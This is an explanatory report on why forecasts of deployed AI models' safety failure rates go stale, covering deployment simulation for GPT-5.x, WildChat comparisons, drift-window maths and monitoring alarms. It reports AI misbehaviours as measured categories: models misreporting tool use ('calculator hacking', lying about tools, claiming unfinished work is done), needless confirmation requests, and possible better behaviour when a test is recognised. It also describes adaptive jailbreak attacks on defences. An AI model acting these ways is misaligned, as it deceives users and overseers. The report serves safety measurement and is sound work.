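That 2.5× is an estimate of the worst staleness error, the part of the error that comes from the age of the data. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from 11 December to 31 January and the check from 12 to 26 March, so the typical gap was about ten weeks. If the imaginary assistant's R of 39.7 per 100,000 were wrong by the same factor, the true rate could be as low as 16 or as high as 99 per 100,000.

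The 2.5× difference between F and S may overstate how much people's requests changed. Rare failures produce only a handful of cases in each simulation, so F and S can differ by chance. The sampled conversations also contain earlier assistant replies, which came from GPT-5.2 in F and GPT-5.4 in S. Some of the difference may come from those replies rather than from what people did.

### Calculator hacking

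The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a failure that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. The researchers forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4. It rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Chance cannot explain the miss. In a sample of 200,000 conversations, about the number available from GPT-5.2, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to three or four cases, while the observed rate corresponds to about 70.

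The three-rate comparison suggests that most of the error came from the simulation and would have remained with fresher conversations. Changed conversations account for a factor of at most about 2.5, so S was at most 1.7 × 2.5, or about 4.3 per 100,000. Even when GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own recent conversations, the simulation therefore produced calculator hacking at no more than about an eighth of the real rate.

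The researchers suspect that such errors arose mainly because they generated responses through a different pipeline from the one that serves users, a problem they say they have since fixed. A less likely cause is that the model behaved better because it recognised a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all conventional test items.

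Tools are still harder to simulate, because the result of a search or a file edit depends on things outside the conversation. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers used a second language model to imitate the tools. A judge model then compared each simulated session with the real one and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. When the second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. OpenAI has since run a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. As simulations improve, the use of old conversations will account for a larger share of the remaining error.

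Calculator hacking also shows how a safety figure can omit a failure nobody has thought to count. The researchers found that their audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. In a sample of 700,000, that rules out new kinds more common than about 3 per 100,000, provided the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times and there were no more than ten new kinds to find.

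### Evidence that old conversations do more damage

The 2.5× comes from a single release. Figures from Williams and colleagues suggest that old conversations misled them more for GPT-5.2. In simulation, GPT-5.2 helped with violent wrongdoing in 6.2 of every 100,000 responses when it answered messages from GPT-5.1's conversations, and in 26.2 when it answered messages from its own, which is 4.2 times as often. The real rate was 24.9, so the simulation was accurate when it used GPT-5.2's own conversations. For sexual content, the simulated rate was 37.8 with GPT-5.1's conversations and 100.3 with GPT-5.2's, and the real rate was 88.7. Williams and colleagues had forecast that sexual content would fall, but it rose by two thirds.

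This reading assumes that the simulated rate listed for each outgoing model comes from that model's own conversations, and that the team did not change the simulation between the two runs. If this reading is right, staleness error exceeded 4× for at least one failure, even though the two sets of conversations were only weeks apart. The GPT-5.1 conversations ended on 9 December, and the GPT-5.2 conversations began on 11 December.

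The new model itself may cause part of the gap. If GPT-5.2 was more likely than GPT-5.1 to begin a sexual story, its logs would contain more conversations with such a story already under way, and the user's next message would often ask it to continue. Even the most recent sample of GPT-5.1's conversations would contain fewer of these.

Failure rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the median kind of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Taken at face value, this means the choice of weeks can matter more than the choice of model. Above the 75th percentile, the change between models was larger, so the biggest changes came with new models.

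The weekly comparison is weaker evidence about traffic than the three-rate comparison. While each model was in use, OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments. These changes could affect failure rates even if people's requests stayed the same.

Chance probably inflates the weekly variation too. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week if they are evenly spread. A failure with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice in a typical week, so its measured rate could easily double or drop to zero by chance. The researchers left out weeks with unusually small samples, but the problem remains for rare failures.

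They had sampled from long periods to get broad coverage and even out seasonal effects, and later concluded that more recent conversations might have worked better. The figures for GPT-5.2 also suggest this, but how short the sampling period should be depends on how much noise the evaluator can accept.

### Did the forecasts beat assuming no change?

Anyone can forecast a new model's failure rates without extra work by assuming they will equal the old model's. The researchers registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would give better forecasts than this assumption, but the results did not support it.

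| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
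| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× | 1.0× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median error was about 1.5× for both methods, but the largest error was 21× for the simulation and about 5× for the no-change assumption.

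For the formal test, the researchers scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the forecast made the number of failures that actually occurred:

score = −[K·ln p + (N − K)·ln(1 − p)]/N

Here p is the forecast rate, and a lower score is better. This rule penalises being wrong by a given ratio more heavily for common failures than for rare ones. Compared with assuming no change, the simulation lost more on fabricated facts, where it was wrong by 2.5×, than on calculator hacking, where it was wrong by 21×. It gained almost as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts. Two or three failures therefore determined most of the overall result, and the simulation's average score was slightly worse than the score for assuming no change (p-value 0.66). The hypothesis had also failed with the original forecasts of 6 March, and with the revised forecasts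 before the researchers corrected an error in the data.

The simulation compared much better with the no-change assumption when rates had changed substantially. Eleven kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption for eight of them. It was closer for three of the nine that changed less. This difference is partly expected, because assuming no change works well wherever little changes. A developer can't know beforehand which failure rates will change, and a predicted jump may come from a fault in the simulation. Still, OpenAI could have used the forecast for lying about tools to anticipate a threefold rise that the old rate did not indicate.

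The simulation also predicted the direction of large changes more reliably than small ones. Across the three releases, it got the direction right for 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content, missing only the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2. For changes smaller than 1.5×, it was right 8 times out of 14, little better than chance.

Tests built from hard cases correctly predicted only 7 of the 13 large changes. To convert the test results into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of disallowed content, relating the logarithm of the hard-case failure rate to the logarithm of the real rate for three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard cases on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. The simulation was more accurate than these estimates for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). The researchers do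 not count this as confirming their second hypothesis, because they had corrected the hard-case estimates after seeing the outcomes.

An overall safety figure can be much more accurate than its parts. The 20 observed rates for GPT-5.4 add up to about 1,444 per 100,000, compared with 1,222 for the forecasts and 1,206 for GPT-5.2's rates. Both estimates are therefore within about 1.2× of the observed total, although these sums count a response with two faults twice. Overestimates offset underestimates, and a few common kinds of dishonesty make up most of the total, so the 21× error on calculator hacking barely affects it. Extremist content could become five times as common without noticeably changing the total.

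### Conversations two to three years old

Williams and colleagues also tested older conversations. They took 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final response. The resulting failure rates differed from those in real ChatGPT use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations.

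Both averages include errors from the simulation, so the ratio between them shows the effect of the choice of conversations better than either average alone. Using public data two to three years old instead of recent private data made the average error about 1.4 times as large. Age may not explain all of that increase, because WildChat's volunteers probably differed from ChatGPT's users even in 2023.

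An error of 2.44× is small for such old data, which suggests that many failures depend more on the model than on recent changes in what people ask. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations were older than the failure.

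Some estimates were off by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll tested five OpenAI models for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and found that 5% of WildChat estimates differed from the real rate by more than a factor of about 11. The old conversations were also a poor basis for comparing models. Williams and colleagues used them to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

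Estimates from WildChat were least accurate for agentic failures, which occur when the assistant uses tools or carries out a task in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll count six kinds of misbehaviour in this group, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. They report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other kinds. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6× that the same article gives for all eight kinds of misalignment, since six of the eight are agentic. A few very large errors may account for most of the 37, so it is better read as a sign that the estimates were very poor than as a typical multiplier.

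About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Requests for long tasks with tools were largely missing, so a safety evaluator using this sample would have little data on them. Old conversations may still give a usable estimate for ordinary chat but a badly wrong one for a product feature newer than the data.

Outside evaluators also can't read the model's private reasoning, which helped OpenAI's graders judge whether the model meant to mislead. In the three-model analysis by Williams and colleagues, removing access to that reasoning raised the average WildChat error for misalignment from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance.

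### How accuracy scores age

OpenAI's study compares only a few periods, so it can't show how error grows month by month. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tracks that growth for task accuracy. It tests 19 open-weight models on 12 datasets of dated items, such as patents to classify, legal citations to match and questions about the news. The models stayed fixed and only the age of the items varied.

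For each model and dataset, the researchers calculated a score for every month or year. They then used the score from one period to predict the score in a later one. If a(t) is a model's score on items from period t, the error of a prediction that is Δ periods old is

error = |a(t) − a(t − Δ)|

The error rose smoothly as Δ went from 1 to 48 months, and again from 1 to 8 years, so old scores didn't suddenly become useless at any particular age. The largest errors grew fastest. The 90th-percentile error, which one prediction in ten exceeds, increased by 2.5 percentage points over the 48 months.

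Scores lost predictive accuracy much faster on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems. Predictions of the next month's accuracy were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points when based on one-month-old scores and 18.7 points when based on twelve-month-old scores. Memorisation may explain some of this increase in error, since a model may have seen older problems and their solutions in training. But when Thomas and colleagues used only problems published after each model's training data ended, the latest month's score still predicted the next month's with 39% less error than an average of all earlier months did.

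On the 12 main datasets, using the previous year's score instead of the average of all earlier years cut the mean error from 3.1 to 2.0 percentage points. The average can also preserve an outdated ranking. When the task was sorting scientific papers by subject, the same Llama model had the highest average in all 11 years tested, although a Qwen model performed best in 10 of them.

An evaluator can't use a standard adjustment to correct for the age of test items, because scores don't always change in the same direction as items get newer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on newer items in a test of scientific citations but better on newer items in a test of news questions.

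The size of these errors cannot be applied to safety rates. The imaginary assistant fails on 39.7 of every 100,000 responses, or about 0.04%, so a change of two percentage points would be 50 times as large as the whole rate. Accuracy scores also average many successes and many failures, whereas a safety rate may be based on a few dozen failures, so chance can hide a gradual change for much longer.

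The general pattern more plausibly carries over. Each dataset covers one task, so the changes in score resemble rate drift within a category more than changes in the mix of requests. A fixed model's failure rate on health questions may likewise change from year to year, and reweighting would not account for that.

The smoothness is less likely to carry over to attempted attacks. Attackers choose their requests to defeat a particular model, whereas nobody wrote the patents or legal opinions in these datasets for that purpose. A method that works can also spread within days, so the attackers' success rate may jump instead of rising gradually.

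## Deciding when to re-estimate the weights

An evaluator who wants current weights must choose how many days of past traffic to average and how long to keep using the result. Both choices depend on how fast the mix of requests changes. An evaluator can calculate the best time window for sampling conversations for a single category whose share of traffic drifts steadily, although Williams and colleagues call the best window "not obvious".

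### The best estimation window

The estimation window is the period of past traffic used to calculate the weights. A longer window includes more conversations, which reduces random error in the measured shares, but it also includes older ones, so the shares lag behind current traffic.

Suppose the evaluator labels *n* conversations a day and the category's weight *w* moves by *d* a day, always in the same direction. A window of *m* days contains nm conversations, which gives the measured share a variance of w(1−w)/(nm). The average conversation in the window is about m/2 days old, so the measured share lags by about dm/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag:

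squared error ≈ w(1−w)/(nm) + (dm/2)²

The variance falls as m grows and the lag rises. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the best window:

m = (2w(1−w)/(nd²))^(1/3)

Sensitive personal requests make up 2.5% of the imaginary assistant's traffic. With 1,000 labels a day and a drift of 0.01 percentage points a day, m is the cube root of 4,875, or about 17 days. At that rate, the category would reach 4.3% in six months. Large categories have moved faster. Writing's share of ChatGPT messages, for example, fell by an average of nearly 0.03 percentage points a day between May 2024 and July 2025.

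| Window | Error from chance (points) | Error from lag (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| 7 days | 0.19 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 17 days | 0.12 | 0.085 | 0.15 |
| 30 days | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 90 days | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The exact window length matters little near the minimum. Windows of 14 and 21 days also give an error of about 0.15 points, and they are better in practice because they contain whole weeks, so weekends don't count too much or too little.

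Halving the error takes four times as many labels without drift, but eight times as many labels a day with drift, because the evaluator also has to halve the window to halve the lag. For a developer that labels a million conversations a day by machine, the formula gives a best window of only 1.7 days. The developer should still use at least a week, because the weekly cycle would distort results from a shorter window.

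An evaluator can also remove the lag by fitting a straight line to the daily shares and using its value for today. The end of a fitted line has about four times the variance of a plain average over the same days, so this method needs a longer window. Over 60 days, the error from chance would be about 0.13 points, slightly better than the 17-day average, provided the drift was steady for those two months. Thomas and colleagues found trends useful for accuracy scores too. Every forecasting method they fitted to monthly scores predicted the next month's score better than the latest score did.

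### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

To use the formula, the evaluator has to estimate the drift, d, from the same noisy counts. With 1,000 labels a day, a trend fitted to one month of sensitive requests has a standard error of about 0.01 points a day, as large as the drift. Three months of data reduce the standard error to 0.002 points a day, but the drift may have changed by then.

Learning theorists have studied this trade-off since 1992, when Bartlett proposed a model in which the data distribution moves by at most Δ between consecutive examples. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, study a learner that uses only the latest m examples. Their bound on its error includes a term that shrinks in proportion to √(c/m), where c measures the complexity of the learner's set of possible rules, and a term that grows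 as (m + 1)Δ. The best m is proportional to (c/Δ²)^(1/3), which leaves an error proportional to (cΔ)^(1/3).

The window formula has the same form. If the window is measured in conversations instead of days, the drift per conversation is Δ = d/n, and the best window contains (2w(1−w)/Δ²)^(1/3) conversations, or about 17,000 for sensitive requests. This is close to the best possible, because Barve and Long proved that no method can beat the (cΔ)^(1/3) rate in the worst case. A developer therefore cannot make up for fast drift by keeping more old logs.

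These results assume that the learner knows Δ. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removes that requirement. Its algorithm starts with a very short window and repeatedly doubles it, comparing the estimates from the shorter and longer windows each time. It keeps the longer window if the estimates differ by no more than chance would explain. A larger difference indicates that the older half of the data comes from noticeably different traffic, so the algorithm stops and uses the shorter window.

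For example, suppose sensitive requests made up 3.1% of traffic over the past 7 days, 3.0% over 14 days, 2.9% over 28 days and 2.4% over 56 days. With 1,000 labels a day, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 0.14 points between the 7-day and 14-day figures and 0.10 between the 14-day and 28-day figures, so the observed differences of 0.1 are consistent with chance. The 28-day and 56-day figures differ by 0.5 points, while chance would typically produce about 0.07, so the evaluator should use the 28-day window. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that their method, which uses more cautious thresholds than these, has an error within a constant factor of the error from the best possible window.

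A constant factor can still be large, so tests on real data are more informative. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) develops a similar method and uses it to track the share of machine-learning preprints that concerned deep learning, which is close to an evaluator tracking a category's share of traffic. The data covered 200 weeks and 118,883 papers, but the method used only 20 papers from each week. The researchers compared the method with fixed windows on this data and on 16 years of apartment sales in Dubai, where prices moved more abruptly.

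| Window (weeks for preprints, months for apartments) | Squared error, preprint share (thousandths) | Squared error, apartment prices |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method did not have the lowest error on either task. A fixed window of 64 weeks was clearly better for the preprints, but 64 months was nearly the worst choice for the apartments. An evaluator with good evidence that a category drifts slowly should therefore use a long window. Adaptive windows are more useful for new products and other traffic with little history.

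*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wavelets to remove noise from the series, achieving the best possible error rates without having to choose a window.

Most of these methods estimate one quantity at a time. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, estimates all the shares together, even when categories appear or vanish. His error measure is half the sum of the absolute errors in the shares, so a percentage point misplaced between recipes and spreadsheets counts the same as one misplaced between everyday requests and attacks. The second mistake distorts a safety rate far more, so it is better to use a separate window for each important category.

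### How long a set of weights lasts

Suppose the developer can accept an error of ε = 5 failures per 100,000 in R from old weights. If a category with failure rate r grows by d a day and replaces everyday requests, which have failure rate b, R changes by d·(r − b) a day. The weights last for

T = ε/(d·|r − b|)

If the share of sensitive requests drifts by 0.01 percentage points a day, R changes by 0.0001 × (400 − 10) = 0.039 per 100,000 a day, and the total change reaches the tolerance in about 128 days. The same drift in the share of attacks changes R by 0.0001 × (4,000 − 10) = 0.399 per 100,000 a day, and the total change reaches the tolerance in 12.5 days, when the attack share has risen only from 0.5% to 0.625%.

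Each category therefore needs its own schedule. The developer could update the weight for sensitive requests once a quarter, but needs to update the weight for attacks every week or two. A shift between two equally safe kinds of everyday request never requires an update. Because a topic classifier counts every category in one pass, separate schedules reduce machine labeling only a little. They reduce human checks of the classifier much more, since the developer can concentrate those checks on attacks.

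Even these intervals are optimistic. At this rate of drift, the window formula gives 10 days for attacks, so the conversations used to estimate a new attack weight are 5 days old on average. That leaves 7.5 days of the 12.5-day interval. Sampling error in the attack share is about 0.07 percentage points, which changes R by 2.8 per 100,000, more than half the tolerance, before any further drift. If sensitive requests grow at the same time, both changes count against the same tolerance.

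The calculation assumes that the drift never reverses. If the attack share moved up or down by 0.01 points at random each day, many of the movements would cancel, and the typical error would take about 157 days to reach 5 per 100,000. To set a schedule, the evaluator therefore has to know whether the changes accumulate, which large week-to-week variation, like that in ChatGPT's failure rates, doesn't show. Even a measured trend is a poor guide for attacks, because attackers change their behaviour when a defence stops them.

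### How many labels it takes to notice a change

A schedule based on the calendar misses sudden changes, so the evaluator also needs an alarm. The simplest is a two-sample test, which compares a category's share in recent traffic with its share in a baseline sample and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. If the baseline sample is very large, the number of recent conversations needed to detect a rise from p₀ to p₁ is about

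N = [(1.645·√(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1−p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of catching a real rise at 80%.

| Change in share | Labelled conversations needed | Days at 1,000 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% to 5% | 310 | less than 1 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 1,600 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% to 0.625% | 21,000 | 21 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 8 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 80,000 | 80 |

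Detecting a change in a rare category takes many labels because nearly all of them go to other conversations. A sample of 8,000 conversations contains about 8 from a category with a 0.1% share, and about 16 if that share doubles. An alarm set to go off at 13 or more would catch the doubling about 81% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 6%. If the baseline share is itself estimated from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 18,500 conversations for similar error rates, because chance affects both counts.

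The rise from 0.5% to 0.625% uses up the tolerance for attacks. An evaluator labeling 1,000 conversations a day would need three weeks to detect that rise, but a steady drift produces it in only 12.5 days. An alarm therefore can't replace scheduled re-estimates of the attack weight unless the developer labels many more conversations.

Monitoring the weights still takes much less work than monitoring R. An evaluator would have to grade a uniform sample of about a million responses to detect a rise in R from 39.7 to 44.7 per 100,000. However, monitoring the weights can detect only mix drift.

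Growth in a rare category doesn't always justify re-estimating the weights. If a category doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic and has the same failure rate as attacks, R rises by 4 per 100,000. If it has the same failure rate as sensitive requests, R rises by only 0.4 per 100,000, and the evaluator could ignore the change unless the failures were unusually severe.

Some categories are too rare to appear in a sample. OpenAI calculates that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of something that occurs about 0.003% of the time. If a category is absent from such a sample, the evaluator can conclude only that its share is probably below that level.

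### Targeted sampling of rare categories

An evaluator can make human labels go further by choosing which conversations people read. The attack classifier from the earlier example (90% of attacks caught, 1% of other requests wrongly flagged) flags 1.45% of traffic, and about 31% of those conversations are real attacks. People could label 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations. The evaluator multiplies the share of attacks in each group by the group's share of traffic and adds the results:

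attack share = 0.0145 × 31% + 0.9855 × 0.05% ≈ 0.5%

The standard error is about 0.07 points. A uniform sample would need about 9,300 labels to do as well.

Human labelling should cover unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones. The unflagged group contains only a tenth of the attacks, but it is so large that most of the remaining uncertainty comes from it. With this classifier, the best split assigns about three quarters of the human labels to unflagged conversations. A new kind of attack that the classifier didn't recognise would also appear in this group.

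OpenAI's LASER, a more elaborate method of choosing conversations, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety evaluation. A sample chosen this way contains a far larger share of difficult conversations than real traffic does. To recover the true shares, the evaluator has to record each conversation's probability of selection and weight the conversation by the inverse of that probability, so one with a 1-in-10 chance counts ten times. Any conversation that had no chance of selection is missing from the estimate.

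Another approach is to label most traffic by machine and use human labels to correct the result. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) averages the machine labels over a large sample, then subtracts their average error, measured on a small sample with true labels. Suppose the classifier flags 1.45% of a million conversations. In a separate random sample of 10,000, it flags 150, but people find only 55 attacks. The classifier's estimate for the small sample is therefore 0.95 percentage points too high (1.5% − 0.55%), and the corrected share for the million is 1.45% − 0.95% = 0.5%.

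This removes the bias however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier saves little work. With the error rates above, the corrected estimate is noisier than the human labels alone, because false flags outnumber real attacks by two to one. Zhang and colleagues multiply the machine labels by a factor chosen to minimise the variance. The best factor here is about 0.3, and the machine labels then reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 28%. Reducing the classifier's false flags would help much more than running it on more conversations.

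### Alarms that someone checks every day

The sample sizes above assume the evaluator runs the test once. A monitoring team runs it repeatedly, and each run is another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a fresh sample every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. If the team tests 20 categories every week, it should expect about 52 false alarms a year.

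Fresh weekly samples also waste evidence, because a small rise may never be large enough to stand out in any single week. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward. Each day the evaluator updates a running sum,

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − k)

where x is the day's count and k is a number between the usual count and the count that would cause concern. In ordinary traffic x is usually below k, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After a rise it climbs, and the alarm goes off when it passes a limit h.

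Suppose a daily sample of 1,000 conversations normally contains 5 attacks, and the evaluator wants to catch a rise to 8. With k = 6.5 and h = 8, daily counts of 8, 7, 9, 8 and 9 bring the sum to 1.5, 2, 4.5, 6 and 8.5, so the alarm goes off on the fifth day. None of these counts is unusual alone, since a count of 9 or more occurs by chance about once every two weeks. A higher h gives fewer false alarms but slower detection, and the evaluator can set it by running the chart on past traffic from a stable period.

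The chart's false-alarm rate depends on how the counts normally vary, so it may be wrong if that variation changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test with a guarantee that needs fewer assumptions. It monitors a failure rate:

1. The evaluator grades a fixed sample of old responses and calculates an upper limit U on the old failure rate.
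2. After each new graded response, the evaluator calculates a lower limit L on the average failure rate since monitoring began. The successive values of L form a confidence sequence, meaning that with a chosen probability they are all correct at once.
3. The alarm goes off if L exceeds U plus a tolerance.

The evaluator chooses a maximum probability, such as 5%, that the test ever raises a false alarm, and this maximum holds however often anyone checks. It holds even if the traffic keeps drifting, as long as the observations are independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried an ordinary confidence limit with a 10% error rate on simulated data. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they checked once, but soon rose above 10% when they kept checking as new data arrived. They could fix this by dividing the permitted error among the checks, but this gave looser limits than the confidence sequence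 did.

The guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm, but detection can still be slow. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a small language model answer exam-style questions and made the questions harder from step 200. The model's average error rate since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. With one true label per step, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raised the alarm at about step 530. Adding 15 machine-labelled questions per step brought the alarm forward to about step 500. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, so a stricter monitor would probably have taken longer.

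Machine labels alone may not be enough to detect a rise in errors. In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The tests that used some true labels detected this at around steps 760 and 800, but one that used only unlabelled images had not detected it by the end.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over all the data since monitoring began. If an assistant behaves well for a year and then gets worse, the good year hides the change for a long time. One remedy, described by Podkopaev and Ramdas, is to start a new test every day and raise the alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of 1 in 365, Lorden's 1971 result implies that the average time to a false alarm is at least a year.

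When failure rates are very low, the simplest confidence limit, Hoeffding's, is too loose because it depends only on the sample size. With a million graded responses, it leaves a margin of about 136 failures per 100,000, more than three times the imaginary assistant's failure rate. A limit that accounts for how little the results vary gives a margin of about 6 per 100,000. The tolerance should also be set relative to R. Podkopaev and Ramdas treat a fall of 5 percentage points in accuracy as serious in some of their tests, but a rise of 5 percentage points in R would make it more than a hundred times as large.

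### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

An alarm that responds to every change in traffic would go off constantly, because some category is always growing. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that the alarm should respond only to changes that make the model perform noticeably worse. People can't reliably identify those changes by eye. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the digits in several ways. Moving a digit within the image looked like the mildest distortion to a person, but it was the only one that consistently and seriously reduced the network's accuracy. In another test, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

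The same distinction exists in the theory of drift. Earlier researchers measured drift by the total change in the distribution, which can be large even when no error rate changes. Mohri and Muñoz Medina replaced this with discrepancy, the largest change in average error across all the rules the learner might choose. For one fixed assistant, discrepancy is the change in its failure rate. A switch from recipes to spreadsheets therefore has a discrepancy of zero if the assistant handles both equally safely.

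An evaluator can monitor the reweighted R, the sum of new weights times old rates, instead of every category's share. R rises quickly when traffic moves from recipes to attacks, but doesn't change when traffic moves from recipes to spreadsheets. For the imaginary assistant, about 21,000 labelled conversations are enough to detect a rise in R of 5 per 100,000, whichever category causes it. Running one test instead of 20 also reduces the number of false alarms.

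Because this alarm uses the old failure rates, it can't detect changes within a category. Detecting those requires a second alarm based on fresh grades for recent responses. The developer can reduce the amount of grading by focusing on the categories that contribute most to R. The share of traffic that the classifier doesn't recognise needs a separate alarm, because the evaluator has no old failure rate for that traffic.

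### Seasonal alarms and planned launches

Regular cycles in usage can set off an alarm when nothing unexpected has happened. With 1,000 labels a day, the weekend jump in personal use of Claude is about ten times the standard error, so an alarm based on weekday traffic would go off every Saturday. Comparing each Saturday with previous Saturdays, or comparing whole weeks, prevents this.

Annual cycles are harder to handle. Tax requests in mid-April and coursework at the start of term are predictable, but the most useful comparison is with the same week a year earlier, which a rolling window no longer includes. Han and colleagues say their method does not solve the problem of seasonal patterns. Until a solution exists, an evaluator can adjust the alarm using last year's change. If a category's share rose by 20% in the same week last year, the alarm can compare this week's share with 1.2 times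 last week's. One earlier year is weak evidence when a product's users are changing, so the threshold should be wider in those weeks.

A seasonal change can still raise R. If people ask more medical questions at weekends and the assistant handles these less well than other requests, its actual failure rate is higher at weekends. The evaluator doesn't need new weights each weekend if the published figure is an average over the whole week, but the developer may also want the weekend figure.

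Product launches also change traffic suddenly, but the developer knows the date and can schedule a re-estimate for each launch without waiting for an alarm. Before the launch, the evaluator should take a final baseline sample and add a category and test items for the new kind of request, such as acting on someone's email.

After the launch, older conversations no longer represent the affected categories. Han and colleagues analyse this case as a change point, where the best window reaches back only to the change. The window therefore restarts at the launch and grows by a day each day. At 1,000 labels a day, it would take ten days to estimate the attack share with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. With 10,000 labels on the first day, the evaluator could reach the same precision that day, so it makes sense to save part of the labelling budget for launches.

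First-day traffic figures may become outdated because some people try a new feature only once. Williams and colleagues began measuring GPT-5.4's real failure rates a week after its release. A developer could similarly replace its launch-day weights once it has a full week of traffic, then check the new weights a month later.

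## How quickly attackers adapt to defences

A defence rate, the share of attacks that a defence stops, can stay accurate for months or for only a few attempts. It stays accurate longest when attackers aren't responding to that particular defence. One detector of jailbreaks (requests written to get around an assistant's safety rules) was tested on attacks that nobody had designed to beat it. It missed 0.2% of them when it was new and 5.5% nine months later. In tests where an attacking program could try again after each failure, the program eventually got past each of two existing defences on more than 90% of harmful requests.

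Attempted attacks cause half of the imaginary assistant's failures, so the number in the formula for R that goes out of date fastest also matters most.

### Spam filters

Spam-filtering researchers studied this problem long before AI assistants existed. In *“In vivo” spam filtering* (2003), Fawcett observed that data-mining researchers had generally treated spam as a static text-classification problem. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who reacts to it. They pointed out that methods for handling drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the filter. The formula for the best estimation window has the same limitation, because it assumes the drift stays the same whatever the developer does.

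Dalvi and colleagues tested a standard filter on 2,412 ordinary messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, and it missed 94 of the spam messages. They then simulated a spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked and could make up to 20 small changes to each message. The filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for those changes missed 93, but the researchers had assumed that each side knew the other's costs and aims. When they restricted the kind of change the spammer could make, the standard filter missed 408 messages and the other missed 164.

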